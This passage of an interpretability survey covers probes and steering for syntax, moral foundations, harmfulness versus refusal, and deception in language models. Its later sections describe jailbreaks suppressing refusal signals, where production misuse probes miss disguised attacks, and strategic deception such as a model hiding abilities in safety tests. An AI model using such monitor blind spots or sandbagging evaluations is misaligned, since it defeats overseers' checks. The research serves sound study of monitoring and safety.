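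Boguraev and Mahowald next applied the direction to GPT-2's processing of the word "and" in 100,000 short passages from books. Passages at the acceptable end joined successive actions, as in "look up and see". Those at the other end listed things, as in "meat and bread". Boguraev and Mahowald propose that "and" has two uses, with a gradual transition between them, and that only one allows a gap. They call the analysis qualitative and noisy, and have not tested the idea on people.

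### Transfer across languages

These experiments were all in English. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions in one language and applied them in others, using four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. Their core languages were English, German, Dutch, French, Italian, Russian and Bulgarian. Like the number features that languages share, filler–gap directions transferred across languages, and their effects were significantly larger than on the controls at every position.

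Transfer between two languages was weaker when their grammars were less alike, and it fell most steeply at the verb. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference for filler–gap sentences. The amount of training text in a language also explained little, although the frequency of a construction did matter within English. Languages that transferred strongly to others also tended to receive strong transfer, and these were mostly the ones whose grammar was closest to the rest of the sample. With 7 to 13 languages per comparison, this is only suggestive.

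These directions held up better than those Kumon and Yanaka had tested. They still mostly outperformed the controls when the possible continuations were new, but this test was easier because the rest of each sentence was unchanged.

### Rival schemes and filler–gap dependencies on the five tests

Probes can approximately recover UD, SUD and constituency trees from models, and the constituency probes are fairly selective and still work on nonsense text. Researchers have not shown that models use any one of these trees over the others, and whether UD or SUD ranks higher depends on the method and the language. The evidence therefore gives no reason to call one of them the model's own grammar.

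The evidence for filler–gap dependencies is much stronger. Whether a sentence has a filler that still needs a gap is readable from position along a single direction, which separates the two cases well enough to change what the model predicts. The direction is selective when tested against controls for agreement and for the predicted words, although learned directions can depend on the training vocabulary. It generalises across constructions, languages and model families, but only partly from one clause to two. Models use this distinction, since changing it makes them predict a gap or stop predicting one. The mechanism is only partly unified, because models use the same heads across constructions but represent the filler differently in each.

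Linguistic theory predicted the sharing, and researchers used that prediction to choose which sentences to pair. The theory did not predict that "who" and "what" would matter so much, or that the same heads would help with agreement. Researchers discovered the first because they had deliberately varied those words, and the second because they ran a broad benchmark. Interventions built on minimal pairs can reveal only differences that somebody thought to include. The search for uses of "and" came closest to finding a category that no theory had named, but Ross had already suggested that "and" in "went to the store and bought" isn't a true conjunction.

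## Moral foundations, a taxonomy from psychology

Some moral psychologists sort moral concerns into categories, much as linguists sort words into word classes. According to Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and others, people's moral judgements draw on a few innate foundations, each linked to a different problem in human evolution. The usual list is care (violated by harm), fairness (cheating), loyalty (betrayal), authority (subversion) and sanctity (degradation). Later versions add liberty (oppression).

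The theory also predicts which foundations belong together. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together.

Psychologists dispute most of this taxonomy. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgements largely come down to perceived harm to someone. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues instead derive seven moral domains from problems of cooperation. A 2023 revision of moral foundations theory splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

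The evidence from other cultures is also mixed. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) cites cross-cultural surveys that support the two groups. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the relations between foundations varied considerably across societies and no single grouping held everywhere. The two groups may partly reflect how Western samples answer the questionnaire, so if a network lacks these categories, the problem could be with the list.

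### Directions from vignettes

Yu and colleagues studied the original five foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from published one-sentence vignettes, such as one about a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. A language model wrote more in the same style, giving over 200 per foundation, and experts checked them. Another set described people who merely break social conventions.

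For each foundation and layer, they subtracted one average activation from another:

v = average for the foundation − average for social conventions

They scaled v to length 1 and used v · h to score new Reddit posts that people had confidently labelled with a single foundation. This is a demanding test of generality because the posts are very different from the vignettes.

In the seven models without post-training, every direction slightly separated its posts from the comparison posts. The median AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, so a randomly chosen loyalty post would outscore a randomly chosen comparison post about 56% of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the layer that separated the same posts best. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B without post-training, the directions tended to score the comparison posts higher at a third of the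 layers on average. Post-training reduced this share to 4%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models distinguish the foundations in a way that matches human judgements. The Reddit scores support a weak version of this claim, but the relations between foundations don't follow the theory's two groups. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the other four. The researchers report these mismatches and point out that the relations also vary among people. But if human moral structure varies that much, many different geometries could match some society's judgements, which makes the claim hard to refute.

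They also take the separate directions as evidence that there are several moral foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. That conclusion seems too strong, because subtracting averages will produce five different directions for almost any five sets of texts on different subjects.

### The angles between 96 directions

Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe for each of the six foundations at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each foundation had 40 pairs of generated sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Every foundation's probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, though on only 16 test sentences. Each probe learned to separate its foundation from neutral text, so this accuracy doesn't show that the care probe, for example, can tell care from fairness.

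The main evidence is the angles between the six probes' directions. Their average cosine was about 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Cosines near 1 would suggest a general detector of moral content, and cosines near 0 would suggest six unrelated detectors. If each direction were made up of a part shared by all six and a part of its own, the shared part would account for about 26% of its squared length.

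To check that this common part was not an artefact, Reblitz-Richardson trained similar probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The figures below are for layer 7, averaged over resampled data.

| Six concepts | Compared with | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts | A matched sentence for each example | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations | A matched sentence for each example | 0.24 |
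| Non-moral concepts | One shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The last row shows that a careless choice of neutral sentences can produce a large common part by itself. Matching avoids that problem, but it does not separate moral content from emotional charge, because moral sentences are often emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control needed to separate them, which would use matched pairs that differ in emotion but not in morality.

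It is also unclear how much of the 75-degree angle between probes reflects a difference between the foundations. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training sentences, so two care probes trained on different sentences would also point in different directions. The nearest available comparison is between directions from 30 published vignettes and directions from the generated sentences, in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B. For the same foundation, the two directions had a cosine between 0.07 and 0.21. This was lower than the average cosine of 0.41, computed by the same method, between *different* foundations within the generated sentences.

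The care directions from the two datasets were thus less similar to each other than the directions for different foundations usually were within one dataset. Reblitz-Richardson emphasises that all six cosines were positive, and with only five vignettes per foundation, noise could have lowered them considerably. Still, the cosines are poor evidence for one stable care direction.

The directions gave no sign of the individualizing and binding groups. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and the theory's split never ranked above fourth at any layer of OLMo-2 1B. With only ten possible splits, even ranking first would not have reached the usual threshold of significance (p < 0.05). Clustering moral sentences without labels barely recovered the foundations, with a best score of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

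Reblitz-Richardson's most consistent grouping was care with sanctity, which shared a cluster at 10 of the 16 layers. Yet the two were less alike than the average pair at all three layers for which the paper gives every cosine. They may share a cluster mainly because neither resembles the other foundations, rather than because both concern protection. Loyalty and authority are a better-supported pair, since they were also close in the models Yu and colleagues studied.

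Moral dilemmas provide some evidence that models reuse these directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on sentences in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. On average, 11.8% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, and the rest lay outside it. For planes of unrelated foundations, the average was 4.4%.

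### Word lists and rival taxonomies

Neither paper ran all the controls that the work on syntax would suggest:

| Control | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Matched comparison texts | Breaches of social convention | A neutral partner for each sentence |
| Emotional tone | Compared average sentiment scores | Not separated from moral content |
| Word-only classifier | None reported | In a companion paper, for moral against neutral text |
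| Different texts | Reddit posts | Published vignettes and dilemmas |
| Random directions in interventions | None reported | Not run |
| Rival taxonomy | Not tested | Not tested |

Yu and colleagues used a word list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, to confirm their features by checking whether they lay close to its words. Someone worried about shortcuts would instead use the list as a baseline and test how well counting its words identifies the Reddit posts.

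The companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), reports that a classifier that used only individual words still scored 86% on the same 240 pairs, compared with about 96% for the probes. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs in which the action stays the same and a milder word changes the moral judgment. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. There were four types of pair, depending on whether the motive, target, consequence or role changed. Probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8%, while the word classifier scored 59.8%.

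This is good evidence that the probe has learned more than a list of words, but weaker evidence that the model derives moral meaning from context. A word classifier has no information about "hurt" if the word wasn't in its training data, whereas a model's vector for "hurt" may already resemble its vector for "humiliate" before the model processes any context. Syntax researchers often used fixed word vectors as a baseline for this reason, and here they would be harder to beat than a word classifier. The probes did best in the middle layers, after the model had combined the words, which is some evidence that it uses context. But these pairs only contrast moral with immoral, so they don't test whether the probe can distinguish one foundation from another.

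None of these studies compared the foundations with a rival list. Schein and Gray's single dimension of harm, Curry's seven domains or the version with two kinds of fairness might fit as well or better. Experience with rival grammars suggests that probes would recover all of them to some extent. Probes for all six of Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts also reached 100% accuracy, so high accuracy is weak evidence for any particular list. A useful control would be to shuffle the moral sentences into six arbitrary groups and train new probes. If the angles between the new directions were about as wide as those between the foundations, grouping the sentences by foundation would have added nothing.

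### Moral topic and moral judgement

"The charity protects children from cruelty" and "the man was cruel to the children" share a moral topic, but most people would approve of the first action and condemn the second. A direction for care could track the topic, the judgement or both.

The sparse-autoencoder features that Yu and colleagues found mostly seem to represent topics. For each foundation, they selected the features whose directions lay closest to v. They then had a language model describe the texts that activated each feature most, and experts checked the descriptions. Some features for care respond to suffering or compassion, but others respond to childcare or low-calorie food. Features for authority include ones that respond to mentions of governments and job titles such as "assistant professor". The researchers found no feature that they could confidently assign to loyalty, which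 they attribute to the limited sample of texts.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) separated topic from judgement more directly in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote minimal pairs with a better and a worse action, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Other pairs involved etiquette, prudence, aesthetics or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

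In each of 14 models, the researchers had already identified ten attention heads that strongly affected moral answers. They then measured the ten heads' share of all heads' total effect. The share for moral pairs was 1.00 times the share for the other norms when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Removing the ten heads' output weakened both kinds of judgement by about a fifth to a quarter. The same heads therefore help to condemn both moral violations, such as mocking a child, and breaches of other norms, such as snubbing a host.

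The models could usually identify which standard applied. When prompted to say what a pair was "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues then removed or swapped the direction for that standard in eight models, which weakened moral judgements by only 2% to 11% in seven of them. They did not compare the foundations with one another. But if models judge morality and etiquette with largely the same heads, they seem unlikely to have separate mechanisms for judging care and loyalty.

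They also found that 91 sparse-autoencoder features in one small Llama model, which had seemed to respond to moral content, mostly detected the word "morally". Changing the last word of the moral prompts from "morally" to "typically" reduced the features' average activation from 0.150 to 0.007. Ending neutral prompts with "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

A direction can also be built directly from moral judgements. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) subtracted the average activation for 48 bad deeds from the average for 48 good ones. The positions of 464 other scenarios along this direction correlated with human ratings of them, so it captures something about moral judgement. But it also overlapped with a direction for grammatical correctness.

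To measure the overlap, Cho and colleagues rewrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds to contain increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation for the model Qwen2.5-7B was 0.46. The model rated a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10. Reversing the moral direction in its activations made such grammar ratings more accurate. Closed models' grammar ratings did not show this effect, although in some of them morality influenced estimates of what objects cost.

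### Steering the foundations

Yu and colleagues added each foundation's direction to a model's activations and had the model answer a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers to that foundation's questions shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. However, for each combination they chose the layer with the steepest rise among those with a nearly linear response. They also report no comparison with random directions. A direction that made a model agree more with every question could have passed this test.

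A more informative test used a direction that runs from authority towards care. Applying it should, for example, make a model's answers to a separate questionnaire more universalist and less traditional. Across six such scores and 14 models, 76% of the changes went the predicted way, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of the scores are averages of others, so these 84 results are weaker evidence than 84 independent ones would be. The models' political self-descriptions shifted as predicted in only 4 of 14 cases.

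Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B impaired the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others. The theory predicts this kind of specific effect, but the experiment also lacked random directions for comparison, and Reblitz-Richardson calls it preliminary.

### Moral foundations on the five tests

Moral foundations can be read from a model's activations, but how well depends heavily on the text. Probes are nearly perfect on short generated sentences, while directions derived from vignettes do little better than chance on Reddit posts. It is doubtful that these methods detect the foundations specifically. Probes for moral content in general outperform word counts, but no comparable test covers the individual foundations, and many of the features linked to them follow the topic of the text. The directions also generalise weakly,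 given the Reddit results and the poor match between directions from different datasets. All this evidence comes from English text.

Steering changes models' answers in partly predictable ways, which suggests that they may use the foundations, but this remains provisional without random directions as a control. The foundations do worst on the fifth test, where loyalty and authority are hard to tell apart and no single direction for care has yet held up across datasets. There is better evidence that models have a general capacity to rank conduct as better or worse, which they also apply to manners and prudence, and that they represent which kind of standard is involved. A model could do both without dividing morality into five or six parts.

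## Harm

In Moral Foundations Theory, harm is what violates the care foundation. Philosophers who study harm itself disagree about what makes an event harmful to someone.

According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the dominant accounts compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In Hanna's version, from *Harm* (2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person would have been better off had it not occurred. A second account compares the person's condition after the event with their condition before it. Rabenberg, in another paper called *Harm*, notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a version of this view in 1990 and rejected it in 2011. Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to a person's interests. This description doesn't specify what the setback is measured against, but Rabenberg counts Feinberg's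 view among the counterfactual ones. Seana Shiffrin drops the comparison and defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will.

In a case Klocksiem (2022) discusses, Batman does not give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman has harmed him, which seems wrong. The historical account avoids this implication because Robin is no worse off than before. But it may also fail to count sabotaging a patient's recovery as harm, since the patient may be no worse off than before.

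The counterfactual account also has a problem with backup causes. If a second thief would have stolen Robin's old clubs a minute later, the first theft hardly made him worse off, so on this account it hardly harmed him. Immerman defends a version of the account meant to solve this problem in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, and reports that the problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the notion of harm.

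Safety datasets avoid these disputes by defining a harmful prompt as one that a policy tells the model to refuse. "How to make a bomb" counts as harmful, although asking leaves nobody worse off on any of these accounts. The label applies to a request rather than an event, and it can change whenever somebody revises the policy. It is easy to apply, but post-training teaches models to refuse these same requests, so "harmful" and "refused" describe almost the same prompts in ordinary data. This makes it hard for researchers looking inside a model to tell which of the two they have found.

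### Harmfulness and refusal

Earlier work had found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the formatting markers that close the user's turn. Both positions have access to the whole instruction, yet removing the markers made models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. This suggested that something relevant to refusal happens between the two positions.

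Zhao and colleagues first located two clusters of activations at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. These clusters can't show whether the activations encode harmfulness or refusal, because the two always go together in them. They therefore added harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster after the markers |
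|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations group mainly by harmfulness at the first position and by what the model is about to do at the second. These had looked like a single category because the usual data contained no cases where they differed. Agreement research has the same problem with sentences that lack an attractor.

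Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction for harmfulness from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. Adding either one to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so counting refusals would not have distinguished the two directions.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether the request could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model usually answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

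The second half of that result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is also a refusal-like word and the refusal direction might promote it whether or not the model represents the cake as harmful. The reverse case is more informative. The model normally answers "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness should have made "Certainly" more likely. The refusal direction instead seems to make refusal words more likely, even when they mean that a bomb is harmless.

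A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao's team replied that "refusal" describes what the direction does, and that it is an open question whether models represent the idea of declining or merely produce the words for it.

The distinction matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, because some of them suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion against one model, Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable, and proposes further training that links the two so that a model refuses what it registers as harmful.

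### What harm probes learn

A detector like this is only useful if the probe has found harmfulness and not some incidental feature of harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of datasets, one of malicious prompts and one of ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then tested probes on malicious datasets that hadn't been used in training. One probe on Gemma-3-27B, which had scored 100% on prompts from its training datasets, recognised 16.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 21.7% in AdvBench. Another, whose malicious training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, recognised 0.0% and 1.2%.

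The phrasing of the datasets may explain much of this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. A probe can separate the two by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. AdvBench consists of instructions, so such a probe would classify nearly all of it as harmless.

To find out how little information the familiar data required, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short sequences of words:

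score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, and "steal" is 30 times as frequent in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, while "recipe" is a fifth as frequent. A prompt containing only those two words has odds of 30 × 0.2 = 6 to 1 of being harmful. Its score is log 6, or 1.8, so the classifier flags it. These classifiers have no access to a language model, but they scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Probes on a model's first layer, which does little processing, also scored 94% to 98%.

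High scores from word counts show that a probe could succeed without detecting harm. To test whether probes actually do this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The design resembles the invented-word test for parse trees, except that here a good probe should change its answer. The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove their original phrasing. In the last two columns of the table, accuracy is the share of these harmless prompts that the probe called harmless.

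| Model | Source of prompts | Original data (%) | Harmful content replaced (%) | Also paraphrased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

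The probes flagged most requests about bread and similarly harmless topics as harmful, but stopped flagging the same requests once they were reworded. They had evidently learned how malicious datasets phrase requests. They had also learned trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues blame the probes for missing the models' concept of harm, rather than concluding that the models lack one. When they asked three of the models to classify the original prompts, accuracy was 96.5% or higher on every dataset. Their explanation is plausible, but the original prompts are also the ones that word counts can sort. Asking the models about the bread prompts would have been a harder test.

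Some probes transfer much better. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) computed directions from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested them on a mixture that included three further sources of harmful and harmless prompts. Across 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.982. It was almost the same in versions of the models that no longer refuse, which agrees with the finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Llorente-Saguer first had to remove a difference in punctuation. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop and most Alpaca prompts did not, so a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by checking only the final punctuation.

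The two papers disagree less than they appear to. AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off. If a bomb prompt scores 6, its bread version scores 3 and the cut-off is 0, the probe ranks them correctly but flags both. Both classes in Llorente-Saguer's training data also consisted of instructions, so telling questions from instructions was less useful for separating the classes.

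### Kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues noticed that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. In June 2026, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, followed seven categories through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. At 39 points in training, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for about 1,000 harmful prompts in each category.

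The seven directions remained distinct throughout training, including in the final model. Those for drugs, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed fairly close together, and the privacy direction stayed farthest away. When post-training began, the privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to a general harm direction.

All seven directions used harmless prompts from Alpaca as their comparison set. Sharing a comparison set can make unrelated directions look alike, as Reblitz-Richardson's control for moral foundations showed, so these directions may have even less in common than their angles suggest. However, much of the directions' arrangement was visible before the model had learned anything, so it partly reflects the vocabulary of the prompts.

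Pace and colleagues also found that the directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well near the start of training, when the model could hardly have had a concept of harm. Rewording the test prompts reduced the early AUROC from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, though violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The most useful comparison paired harmful prompts with the "bread" versions from Wang and colleagues, which had exposed the weakness of earlier probes. On these pairs, the untrained model scored near chance, and the score tended to rise over training. This is some of the best evidence that models learn something about harm beyond phrasing.

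The steering results were similar. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the final model incoherent or had no reliable effect, while those from about step 100,000 onward changed how often it refused. Adding a direction could raise refusals from 31% of prompts to nearly all of them, but subtracting it lowered them only modestly. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that they measured refusal as a stand-in for harmfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also judged the prompts differently.

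Dividing harm into finer categories does not make the directions more reliable. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes for 55 subcategories of harm on Llama-3.1-8B, with only ten harmful prompts for each. Average accuracy was about 90% on the test data and 60% to 65% on data from other sources.

Even one general direction depends on how researchers compute it. Llorente-Saguer summarised each prompt in two ways, using either the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens or the last token's activation alone. In four post-trained models, the resulting directions were about 73 degrees apart at the same layer, although each still detected harmful prompts well when applied to the other kind of summary. Other researchers use the last-token method to find refusal, so the gap could reflect the difference between harmfulness and refusal, or it could come from the summaries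 themselves. Researchers can't tell which from prompts that are all either harmful and refused or harmless and accepted.

Within the first method, the signal was fairly concentrated. When Llorente-Saguer removed the direction and searched again, the average AUROC was only 0.598.

### Misuse probes in production

The best case for harm probes comes from companies that stopped looking for harm in general and now look for specific kinds of misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

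A monitor for a public service has to raise very few false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, a probe that catches 80% of malicious prompts and flags 1% of the rest will produce 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore set their cut-offs using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text.

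| Type of prompt | Error | Linear probe (%) | Selected probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarm | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 8.20 | 11.48 | 19.67 |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
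| Attack requests in very long prompts | Missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
| Attacks disguised in a narrative | Missed | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If ten tokens of an attack request score 8 each and the other 9,990 tokens score −1, the average is (80 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.99, far below a cut-off of 0. The selected probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be 8. But taking maximums makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because a single high score can trigger one, and one of the other designs flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

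Training data mattered as well as design. Security experts wrote and labelled harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. A probe that relies on words like "breach" and "exploit" will misclassify these questions, so training on them discourages the shortcut that Wang and colleagues exposed. Kramár and colleagues also had the probe pass uncertain cases to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

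Newer probes also follow what a model does over a long task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) splits such sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. Its probe for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, detected 93.1% of harmful chunks while flagging 5.4% of harmless sessions. A language model that read the text detected 72.7% of harmful chunks. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe raised a false alarm in 0.56%. In recordings of successful attacks on Beam, it flagged all but a few, which would have cut the attackers' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, though the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

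In this work, a language model labels each chunk harmful or harmless by answering a fixed set of questions about cyber policy. Purely defensive work such as writing patches is always harmless, stealing credentials is always harmful, and the label for scanning a network depends on the purpose. If the answers conflict, the researchers leave the chunk unlabeled and exclude it from the evaluation. The 93.1% therefore covers only cases that are clear under the policy. Alfano and colleagues expect that other kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, will need their own policies, data and tests.

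These probes show that reading activations can work outside the laboratory, but they are weaker evidence about what the model itself represents. The Beam probe has about 350,000 parameters and was trained on over a million labelled chunks. The control tasks for word classes showed that a powerful probe can learn a category that the network does not mark in any simple way, though this is acceptable if the probe is used as a monitor.

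### Harm on the five tests

Researchers can read harmfulness from the activations of many models if they look at the right position and don't mistake refusal for harmfulness. General harm probes mostly fail the selectivity test because they respond to phrasing and trigger words. Including hard look-alikes in the training data helps, and the rise from chance on the "bread" pairs in Olmo suggests that the activations contain a signal that a better probe could find. Some directions transfer well between datasets, but others fail badly. The successful misuse probes cover only one domain and still miss many disguised attacks.

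Harm partly passes the test of use. Adding the harmfulness direction changes a model's answer about whether a request is harmful, as the theory predicts, but the evidence comes from a few fairly small models. Harm currently fails the fifth test, because harmfulness and refusal turned out to be different signals, and the kinds of harm share some structure but don't reduce to a single direction.

The experiments here all concern requests that a policy forbids. None of them tested whether a model follows any of the philosophers' accounts of harm, and prompts labelled for refusal could not test this. A test would need minimal pairs about events, such as Batman withholding new golf clubs from Robin and Batman taking away the clubs Robin already has.

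## Deception

A request's wording shows what it asks for, but whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and wants. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may be mistaken. It lies if it asserts something it believes to be false. It deceives if it tries to make someone believe something false, which it can do without lying. For example, a seller who knows that a car's brakes are failing can answer a question about them by truthfully saying that the car passed its inspection in March. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models reliably deceive in this way, and disputed the common assumption that detecting lies is enough to detect deception.

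Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might hide its abilities in a safety test so that its developer will deploy it.

A model can also represent deception without engaging in it. To summarise a novel about a swindler, it has to keep track of who is fooling whom, but the summary can be honest. Syntax has no counterpart to this distinction, since "keys" is plural and takes a plural verb whether the model reads the word or writes it. A probe meant to detect whether a model is deceiving its reader may instead detect that the text is about deceit.

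### Why labels are hard to get

Researchers can see whether a noun is plural, but to label an answer as deceptive they need to know the model's beliefs and aims. Smith and colleagues point out that we usually infer any one of beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. We know roughly what an animal wants, so its actions tell us something about its beliefs. We are unsure of both a chatbot's beliefs and its aims, and its only actions are usually more text.

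Apparent deception can also be a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without trying to, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to users named Alice, but such a model is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers would have to vary what the other person believes and see whether the model adapts.

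Role-play makes labelling even harder. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which counts as dishonest under the benchmark's rules. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story, so the lie may belong to a fictional character rather than to the model.

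A prompt may even change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think Gemini may have sincerely believed this.

In another case, a user told Gemma 3 27B that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help make a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Anyone who labeled the response by its letter alone would count it as deception, even though Gemma had told the user what it was doing.

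Many researchers therefore study lies instead. They take a model's belief to be whatever answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. This is more practical, but it assumes that the belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Others rely on the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept this approach for current models, but a detector tested only on deception that appears in written reasoning may miss deception that doesn't.

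### Truth probes

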